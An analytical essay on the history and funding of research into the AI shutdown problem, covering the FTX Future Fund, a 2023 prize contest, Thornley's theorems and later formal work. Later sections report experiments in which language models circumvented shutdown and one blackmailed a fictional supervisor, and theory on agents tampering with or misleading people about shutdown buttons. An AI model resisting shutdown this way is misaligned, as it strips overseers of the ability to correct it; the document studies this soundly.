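This evidence is limited. Thomas and Eli were writing about decision theory and infra-Bayesianism, which are distinct from corrigibility, and people who write overviews of a field are probably not typical newcomers. The Open Philanthropy fellows are a larger group, but they were already machine learning researchers when they applied. Still, the evidence suggests that a newcomer in 2022 could know MIRI's research well, admire it and decide to do something else.

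### Pay, prestige and belief

Researchers' own statements mostly suggest that they chose their work because of what they believed about the research. Thomas wrote that he would completely change his mind about Hadfield-Menell's ideas if somebody found a way to get them into a deep learning system. A higher salary for working on those ideas would not have answered that objection. Christiano, who had run a team at one of the leading language-model companies, left to found a theory group that still had only two researchers in early 2022, so he can't have been following the crowd.

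Such statements are only partly reliable, because few people say they chose a research topic for the money. Researchers also pick up beliefs from the people they work with. Redwood ran a shared office in Berkeley where staff from MIRI, Open Philanthropy and the Alignment Research Center often worked. A newcomer there would have quickly learned which projects the others respected. Taylor had noticed years earlier that research outsiders understand brings both money and prestige.

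The effects of money and belief are also hard to separate because the scaling results increased both. If loss falls predictably as models grow, safety researchers have reason to study large models and investors have reason to pay for them. The investors probably did not change many minds about how people would build advanced AI, but they did fund several dozen jobs for researchers who expected it to come from large models. Without those jobs, some of these researchers would have had to do cheaper research, possibly including theory.

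The Alignment Research Center (ARC) provides the closest thing to a test of whether pay alone could attract theorists. It offered up to $400,000 a year, but by mid-2023 its theory team still had only three permanent members, according to ARC's *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. Limited funding may have slowed its hiring. The EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* records little more than $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center* lists another $1.25 million that November. Slow growth was also partly ARC's choice, since it planned to hire only one or two people in early 2022. The best-documented salary for theorists who could have worked on the shutdown problem was for work on a different problem, which concerned trained networks.

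## The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

For most of 2022, AI safety researchers could apply to a second very large funder. In February, the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund to support ambitious projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*, the fund planned to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year and possibly as much as $1 billion. *EA Updates for April 2022* (2022) pointed out that even the lower figure would have put the fund at a similar level to Open Philanthropy.

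Nick Beckstead ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. At Open Philanthropy, Beckstead had led the 2016 investigation of MIRI and helped set out the thinking behind the 2021 competition for work on deep learning. If he had made every decision himself, the fund would probably have chosen much the same AI research as Open Philanthropy, but he and his colleagues wanted to test ways of giving money away that relied less on their own judgement.

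### Three routes to a grant

The fund published a progress report on the EA Forum in June 2022. By then it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth about $20 million. The table divides them by route, using rounded figures.

| Route | Awards | Amount | AI awards | AI amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $27 million | 15 | $5 million |
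| Chosen by staff | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |

The open call began on February 28 and lasted three weeks. More than 1,700 people and organisations applied, and the fund accepted 4 per cent of them. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund supported 18 per cent of these. It decided most cases within about two weeks, but spent a lot of time debating the borderline ones.

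An applicant proposing to work on the shutdown problem would have had mixed prospects. Applications squarely within the fund's areas of interest, which included AI, did much better than average. But one of the staff's most common complaints was that applications were too vague or not practical enough, and they found a prototype or first draft much more interesting than an abstract description of a plan. A theorist could have met this standard by sending a partial proof.

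Staff chose the third group of grants themselves, from projects they already knew about and thought were good. They noted that this was much like Beckstead's earlier work at Open Philanthropy, and expected that most of the best projects would have found funding anyway. More than half of the fund's money went to these grants, but only one of them was for AI.

The fund's most unusual route was regranting, in which it gave individuals a budget to award at their own discretion. It explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (2022) that it did this because large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. The program started with about 20 regrantors and had more than 100 by April. Their budgets ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and the fund set aside more than $100 million for the trial, which was planned to last about six months. More than 50 other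 people could recommend grants but had no budget, and the fund assigned people to the two groups partly at random.

A regrantor who found a promising project sent it to the fund's staff, who usually replied within 72 hours. They mainly checked whether the grant might do harm, involve a conflict of interest or have bad effects on the community. They didn't have to be convinced that it was the best use of the money.

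### Why regranting might have helped theorists

Formal corrigibility theory had few supporters, so it was likely to do badly wherever several people had to agree on a grant, but under regranting it needed only one. For example, if a regrantor with $250,000 had read Carey's paper and wanted someone to build the small override module he proposed at the end, she could have offered a mathematician a year's salary without first persuading Open Philanthropy's advisors, or anyone else, that theorems about idealised agents would help with deep learning.

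The fund's staff thought the regranting scheme was working. Most of the regrants went to projects the staff would not otherwise have known about, and they liked the wider range of views the scheme brought in.

But regrantors had less reason to be adventurous than this suggests. The fund paid them for the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and part of that pay depended on whether its staff later chose to support the same projects. A regrantor who wanted to earn more would therefore have favoured projects that the staff were likely to approve of. The staff estimated that they would probably have been willing to make about 80 per cent of the regrants, by value, without any special deference to the regrantors. The remainder, about $6 million across all subjects, depended on the regrantors' own taste. If the proportion was the same for AI, about $2 million of this went to AI.

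A theorist also had to know a regrantor or be noticed by one, and the fund did not publish the regrantors' names. Somebody like Holtman, who worked alone, would have found regranting hard to use. More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by June. People who discussed the June report thought keeping the names private was sensible, since applicants might otherwise have overwhelmed the regrantors or tailored proposals to their known opinions. Some worried about favouritism, and one pointed out that the open call had balanced this by giving outsiders a way in. The fund had no plans to repeat the open call in the next few months, because it had taken about twice as much work as expected.

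### How much went to theory

The fund also published lists of its grants, which by late July 2022 included 112 awards worth about $91.3 million. An award counts here as AI safety if its main stated purpose is research, training, policy or public education about risks from AI or how to align it. Thirty-two awards meet this definition, and they are worth about $12.4 million, or 14 per cent of the total value, close to the 15 per cent in the June report. The definition excludes two mixed awards, one for immigration and AI policy and the other for an organisation that also worked on biological risks.

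| Type of AI safety award | Awards | Amount | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments on learning systems | 11 | $7.8 million | 63 per cent |
| Formal theory | 2 | $1.7 million | 14 per cent |
| Training, surveys, public education and research with no stated method | 19 | $2.9 million | 23 per cent |

The largest AI safety award on the list was $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. This award made up most of the money for experimental work. Other awards supported a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, and a study of whether language models might learn to deceive and persuade people.

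No award on the list mentions corrigibility or shutdown, but one was for agent foundations. A regrantor gave $200,000 to the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an academic research and advocacy organisation, to employ a mathematician for one and a half to three years. The mathematician was to work with Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism. This award was the closest on the list to corrigibility, because Kosoy's theory might help with a robot like Carey's. However, it funded her wider research programme, and the mathematician might never have studied shutdown.

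The other theoretical award was much larger, at $1.5 million. It went to Lionel Levine, a professor at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators in the mathematics department. The fund's staff cited his application as a notable example of one they found through the open call. Corrigibility research badly needed more mathematicians, but the award description doesn't specify which problems Levine's group would study.

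These two awards give little support to the idea that regranting was especially good for theory. The professor of mathematics came through the open call, which the staff liked less. On the list, 3 per cent of the AI safety money given by regrantors went to formal theory, compared with 31 per cent of the money given through other routes. Each figure depends on a single award, so the difference may be chance.

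Two other awards had some connection with the subject. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, received $800,000 to develop algorithms that learn what people value and still work in new situations. A competition for school and university students received $100,000 for work on how to find out what an AI system believes, the problem Christiano had posed at the Alignment Research Center. Counting the competition as theory would raise theory's share only slightly.

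The list is incomplete. It has 20 AI safety regrants, while the June report counted 60 for AI, and it has no entry matching the $5 million AI award chosen by staff. Theory received between 8 and 9 per cent of the fund's AI spending up to June if none of the missing money went to it. The missing awards include many small ones to students and other individuals, some of whom may have worked on formal problems.

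Even the lower estimate is a larger share than theory received from Open Philanthropy, which was at most about 3 per cent of its technical money in 2022. The Future Fund awarded about as much to clearly theoretical projects in a few months as Open Philanthropy did in the whole year. Both funders still put most of their money into experiments.

### A prize for arguments and a stake in Anthropic

The fund also wanted to test prizes. Its staff had drafted some by June, and in September 2022 they announced one for arguments about the risks from AI. Such a prize rewards people for changing a funder's mind about how dangerous AI will be, rather than for making AI safer. Yudkowsky's argument that corrigibility conflicts with goal-directed reasoning would have suited it better than a new design for a shutdown button.

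FTX's stake in Anthropic was an investment that could earn a profit, unlike the Future Fund's grants. The $580 million round that Bankman-Fried led was more than four times everything the fund had awarded by June and about 29 times its awards for AI, though other investors contributed part of that sum. Adding the investment to the grants would greatly overstate FTX's support for safety research, because most of the money was for a business that built language models.

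The investment probably did more than the grants to draw researchers towards those models. It helped fund a large employer, while many of the fund's AI awards would have supported one person for a few months. But neither could have influenced what anyone chose to work on in 2018.

### The collapse

The fund's team resigned on November 10, 2022. They wrote that they could no longer do their work or process grants, and that they had "fundamental questions" about the legitimacy and integrity of the business that had funded them (The Block, *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*). All five people who ran the fund, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, signed the letter. FTX and its sister company, the trading firm Alameda Research, filed for bankruptcy that month after misusing customers' money. Bankman-Fried was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for a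 multibillion-dollar fraud (Fortune, 2024).

Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* that the team were devastated that there were likely to be many grants the fund had promised but not paid. No public total exists for these unpaid grants. In June the fund had expected to make about $25 million of further grants soon, which gives some idea of how much could have been in progress at any one time.

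The fund's overall total is also uncertain. The EA Forum lists its lifetime grants as around $100 million, less than the $132 million the fund had reported by June. The lower figure may come from the published lists, which left out many awards. An announced award is also not proof that the recipient was paid, and this applies to Levine's $1.5 million and the position with Kosoy.

### Clawbacks

Researchers who had been paid could instead face a clawback, a demand to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, the people managing what is left of it can make such demands for money it gave away beforehand. Recipients are not necessarily protected even if they spent a grant as intended. A postdoctoral researcher could therefore have been asked to return a grant after doing three months of research and spending the money on rent.

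*FTX Examiner Report*, a forum post, quotes a bankruptcy court examiner's account of how FTX's lawyers went about recovering charitable donations. The lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 donations by FTX's companies. They pursued the largest first and worked down until they reached donations that would cost more to recover than they were worth. They had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without going to court, and were still considering how to recover more.

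According to the post, many people with grants of less than $50,000 had received clawback letters. Ten of the 20 AI safety regrants on the fund's list were for $50,000 or less, so individual researchers could have received letters too. Open Philanthropy's lawyers prepared guidance for charities affected by the case. But there is no public record of which AI safety researchers received letters, or of anyone who gave up corrigibility research because of one.

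The largest documented settlement was with Effective Ventures, a group of charities that included the Centre for Effective Altruism. It agreed to repay $26,786,503, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *habryka's quick takes*. One commenter there thought the group's American charity had probably concluded that it had no workable defence for the 2022 payments, and had settled in return for FTX dropping its claims to earlier ones. About $750,000 of the money had been for the Long-Term Future Fund. Effective Ventures said it had already found the money for the settlements, and that none of its projects would have to contribute more.

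Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, had a harder time. By its own account, it received around $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and shared offices when FTX collapsed. It offered to hand over much of its remaining assets and cash. FTX's representatives rejected the offer, made no counteroffer and began formal proceedings. Lightcone did no formal corrigibility research itself, but much of the discussion of corrigibility took place on its forums, so a large repayment could have hurt the field indirectly.

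Fortune reported that FTX won court approval in October 2024 to repay its customers in full. The approval did not by itself release charities from the claims against them.

### Could the fund have caused the decline, or ended it?

The fund could not have caused the decline, which had begun by 2018, four years before the launch.

The count of formal works has no entry for 2022, and the fund is unlikely to be the reason. It supported a nine-week summer course in machine learning for up to 100 students, some of whom might otherwise have become interested in theory. But even a talented student who started in the spring would have been unlikely to release a new theorem on shutdown by December. The fund's collapse came too late to affect the 2022 count, since only seven weeks of the year were left.

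It is harder to say whether the fund would have ended the decline if it had survived. Theory was cheap to fund. The award for Kosoy's programme came to about $67,000 to $133,000 a year for one mathematician, so $1 million could have supported someone for at least seven years. The field was so small that two or three new authors would have made a visible difference, and supporting them would have cost well under 1 per cent of what the fund had awarded by June.

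The fund had also started to bring in people suited to formal corrigibility research. A mathematics department with $1.5 million for alignment theory might have taken up the shutdown problem. The staff expected the regranting scheme to continue in some form after its trial, so it might have brought in more theorists.

However, the fund's money would have solved the field's problem only if the problem was a lack of money. MIRI already had money and people who understood the subject, and had not gone back to it. The Future Fund would have had to find people who wanted to do the work that MIRI's staff had chosen not to do. None of its known awards suggests that it had found them, and it did not publish the applications it turned down. The most one can say is that the fund had begun to pay for theory in general, which made a revival of corrigibility research somewhat more likely.

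The collapse probably made money harder to get. In a comment on its April 2023 grants, the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) explained that it was unsure of its future income and had put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants that passed its usual standard. It did not explicitly blame FTX, but the Future Fund had supported many of the same kinds of people, such as students and independent researchers who wanted a few months to study AI safety. They now had one fewer place to apply.

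Theorists with unusual ideas and no employer would have been among the most exposed to such cuts. Because the collapse came in November 2022, any loss to corrigibility research would have come mostly in 2023 and later, after the decline had taken place. The collapse did not end all funding for the subject, since a prize for progress on the shutdown problem went ahead without the Future Fund.

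## What happened when money was offered for the shutdown problem

Late in 2022, around the time the Future Fund collapsed, a small project called AI Alignment Awards offered cash prizes for work on the shutdown problem. If lack of money had been holding the theory back, the prizes should have led to new results in the years that followed.

### The contest

The organisers ran two contests, one on shutdown and one on goal misgeneralisation, where a trained system stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. They knew of only a handful of serious attempts at these problems. In *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* they wrote that their main audience was people who had never done alignment research. Entrants had 500 words to propose a design, define the problem more rigorously or give new reasons why it was hard. The planned top prize was $100,000, but the organisers expected most prizes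 to be between $1,000 and $20,000.

The money came from Open Philanthropy, which gives the amount as $75,000 over 18 months, about 1 per cent of its 2020 award to MIRI. It updated the figure in January 2024, after the contest had ended, so it may have originally promised a different sum.

Nate Soares, lead author of the 2015 paper, was one of four judges. The others were John Wentworth, Richard Ngo of OpenAI and Lauro Langosco, a doctoral student at Cambridge. One commenter counted only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference among the four, and warned that the panel would look very strange to researchers outside the alignment community. The organisers replied that they had not designed the contests to attract established researchers.

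Akash (2023), one of the organisers, announced the results that July in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. The two contests received 118 entries and awarded seven final prizes, four of them for work on the shutdown problem.

| Winner | Prize | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Elliott Thornley | $16,000 | theorems on why the shutdown problem is hard, and a proposed solution |
| Maximilian Snyder | $11,000 | a proof that two desirable conditions conflict |
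| Ethan Perez, Sam Ringer and colleagues | $6,000 | tests in which training with human feedback made language models express more desire to avoid shutdown |
| Elliot Nelson | $6,000 | a way to make an agent value shutdown as a chance to have its beliefs corrected |

Perez and colleagues had released their paper in 2022, so the prize probably didn't prompt it. Nelson's entry was a proposal rather than a proof. The contest therefore paid $27,000 for two formal results.

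Snyder's result is short enough to illustrate. One of his conditions is that if two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected utility. The other is that if one action does better than another both when shutdown happens and when it does not, the agent should prefer it, even if the two actions make shutdown more or less likely. An agent that satisfies this second condition will not pay to influence its own shutdown. Suppose it has four options (the figures are illustrative):

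| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility if shut down | Utility if not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| B | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| C | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9 |

The agent must prefer A to B, because A does better whether or not shutdown happens. It must prefer B to C, because they make shutdown equally likely and B has the higher expected utility. The same two arguments require it to prefer C to D and D to A, so its preferences form a cycle. Any solution to the shutdown problem must therefore give up at least one of the conditions. Soares expected this to be useful for testing proposals.

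The earlier AI Alignment Prize, funded by Paul Christiano, had gone less well. It accepted work on any part of alignment and ran for about a year. Mowshowitz and Slepnev report in *Announcement AI Alignment Prize Round 4 Winners* that the last round, in the second half of 2018, received 10 entries and paid out $20,000. They ended the prize because participation had been falling from round to round. So corrigibility theorists could have competed for prize money in the first year of the quiet period. The 2023 contests paid about three times as much in final prizes as that last round and attracted almost twelve times as many entries, though each required only 500 words.

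### Thornley's theorems

Thornley was a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford. His entry contained two theorems, and the published version, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024), has three. The 2015 theorems covered agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's apply to a wider class of agents and describe how a trained agent chooses, so they don't require anyone to have written a utility function into it.

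The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, wants better outcomes to be more probable, and doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and try to cause one if it prefers what happens after a press. It will leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

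The Second Theorem shows why a useful agent will rarely lack such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. He also assumes that its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent between any given short run and at most one long run. The agent can be indifferent about only six of the 36 possible pairs, and in the other 30 it has a reason to influence how long it runs.

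The Third Theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent shutdown. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts in the second time step than 50 in the first will give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would come before the second step. Agents have to be patient to be useful, but the more patient they are, the more they will give up.

Developers might try to train an agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, but Thornley doubted that they could be confident in the result. They could punish the agent for blocking the button, but it might still build a decoy, mislead the person about to press the real one, or get another agent to interfere. Nobody understands trained systems well enough to tell a general aversion to tampering from a set of aversions to specific kinds of tampering.

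### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's solution is to drop the assumption of completeness. An agent has what he calls a preferential gap between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither when one of them gets slightly better. In the example, the agent would have no preference between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, and still none if the long run offered five. It would still prefer five facts to three in runs of equal length, so it could work competently without any reason to make its run longer or shorter. Utility indifference, by contrast, depends on an exact balance that any small gain can upset.

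Thornley proposed training such an agent by putting it in the same environment many times and rewarding it for choosing evenly between the available lengths. He acknowledged that the agent might lose its gaps as it became more capable. It might also be hard to train out behaviour like that of the agent in the 2015 coin example, which built a mechanical arm.

He and several colleagues then tested the idea on small learning systems. A 2026 paper by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, including Thornley, scores agents that collect coins in a grid, where pressing a button delays the end of the run. The first score, neutrality, is

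Neutrality = −Σ Pr(*l*) log₂ Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the probability that the agent's run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, the score is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The second score is

Usefulness = Σ Pr(*l*) × (coins the agent expects in a run of length *l* ÷ the most it could expect in a run of that length)

Their agents learned to do almost as well as possible on both.

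The main objection is that these scores leave out lost performance. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the method imposes a high safety tax, a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run and two in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends its run and gets two coins. A neutral agent extends its run half the time and averages 1.5, yet both agents have a usefulness of 1. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still extend its run only half the time and average 50.5.

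Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The design reduces usefulness most in tasks where the operators would want the agent to carry on for longer, and the reduction could be small if the operators set the length of the run themselves. Thorstad has shown that the design makes agents less useful in some settings, but not that it fails to make them accept shutdown.

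He also has doubts about the First Theorem, which he thinks describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes might also mind ignoring one. But Carey's faulty robot treated a shutdown order as evidence and kept running, so this reply works only if the agent's beliefs are roughly right.

### The count for 2023 to 2026

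By the rule used for 2014 to 2022, at least eight works from January 2023 to early October 2026 count, including Thornley's and Snyder's.

Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) models an agent whose first decision may affect whether a person asks it to shut down, and whose second determines whether it and any subagents do so. They propose a property called shutdown instructability. As *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) summarises it, the agent always shuts down on request, shutting down is never harmful, and the agent makes sure it receives the request whenever carrying on would do more harm than good. Carey mentioned the paper in a comment under the contest results and argued that corrigibility is not quite what a safety guarantee needs. *Quantifying stability* is also in the count, and its weaker definition covers agents that eventually shut down,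 even if they resist at first.

Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed that training doesn't determine an agent's goals in situations it has never met. They took a reward function under which the agent would choose shutdown, and swapped the reward for shutting down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. A sufficiently patient agent will then avoid shutdown. If there are many such states, most possible reward functions favour staying on. Thorstad objects that these functions are not equally likely, because trained systems apply what they have learned to new situations.

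Three works date from 2025. Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* disputes the hopeful conclusion of *The Off-Switch Game*. *Corrigibility Transformation* is about constructing goals that let people correct them. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues argue for incomplete preferences too. According to a summary in *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, they hold that evading shutdown should be infinitely worse for an agent than failing at its task.

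| Year | Work | Confirmed funder |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Carey and Everitt, *Human Control* | none confirmed |
| 2023 | Krakovna and Kramar, *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* | none confirmed |
| 2023 | Thornley, contest entry and later papers | Center for AI Safety; Forethought Foundation; AI Alignment Awards |
| 2023 | Snyder, contest entry | AI Alignment Awards |
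| 2024 | *Quantifying stability* | none confirmed |
| 2025 | Neth, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* | none confirmed |
| 2025 | *Corrigibility Transformation* | none confirmed |
| 2025 | Benavoli and colleagues, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* | none confirmed |
| 2026 | none found | |

Thornley's papers share a row because his entry already contained both the theorems and the design. The count leaves out proposals to give an AI the goal of being shut down, such as *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), because they are arguments rather than theorems. In that paper's scheme, an AI too weak to shut itself down does a secondary task, either as a fallback or because its operators promise to shut it down afterwards. According to the paper itself, a more capable system might choose a destructive way of shutting down, or first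 build other AI systems to make sure the shutdown succeeded.

Eight works in three and three quarter years is about 2.1 a year, up from 1.2 a year from 2018 to 2022. The earlier count gave 1.75 a year for 2014 to 2017, but it missed a 2017 paper listed in Thornley's bibliography, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, which raises that rate to 2. Output therefore recovered to about its original low level.

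The contest can explain only part of this recovery. Excluding its two winners leaves six works, or about 1.6 a year. Carey and Everitt were already in the field, and they released their paper by May 2023, before the contest had a winner. Most of the other authors had no earlier work in the count, and some were philosophers. Thornley and Neth both published in *Philosophical Studies*, where theorists could reach readers outside machine learning.

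Larger programmes have since opened to theorists. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to award about $40 million. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million. Neither is confirmed to have funded any work in the count, but new grant holders would have had little time to finish a theorem by October 2026.

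### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI, by contrast, made policy and communications its main priorities in 2023, ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than humans, or at least to build the legal and technical capacity to stop dangerous projects later.

MIRI gave pessimism about technical work as a main reason. It thought the field was very unlikely to learn how to align such systems in time, and that nobody, including MIRI, had made much progress compared with what was needed. Some staff had also found OpenAI's newest language models more impressive than they expected, while the public and policymakers had been more receptive to warnings about extinction. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term.

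This pessimism was about alignment in general, so it is not a new judgment on the shutdown problem. Soares called Thornley's entry "a great start" that same year. But although MIRI still had access to the large cryptocurrency gift of 2021, it has no confirmed entry in the new count either. MIRI was moving its effort elsewhere while its co-author of the original paper helped judge other people's theorems.

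### Other reasons for the recovery

The contest coincided with changes that could have revived interest in the shutdown problem without any prize. Language models became much more capable, companies began turning them into autonomous agents, and leading scientists warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The problem looked much less hypothetical than it had in 2014. Thornley's paper opens with the new agents and cites tests in which language models' output expressed a desire to avoid shutdown.

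Experiments soon made the shutdown problem more concrete by giving researchers something to measure. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. The results are therefore weak evidence that these models value their own survival.

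Such experiments may also have drawn people away from theory. Perez later co-wrote a study in which a model blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid shutdown. New tests are still appearing, including *ShutdownMod*, released in October 2026, which cites three of Thornley's papers. Thornley, the contest's most productive theorist, now does experiments too, including the coin-collecting study.

These changes mean the contest cannot be credited with the whole recovery, but they do not account for the contrast with MIRI. MIRI received $14.6 million of general support and chose other subjects, whereas a $75,000 grant for a named problem helped support a philosopher who was still working on it in 2026. He already had a university post, and $16,000 would not have paid for even one year of his work, so the prize probably mattered more for drawing attention to the problem than for funding the research.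 It also produced few successors, since neither Snyder nor Nelson has a confirmed later work in the count.
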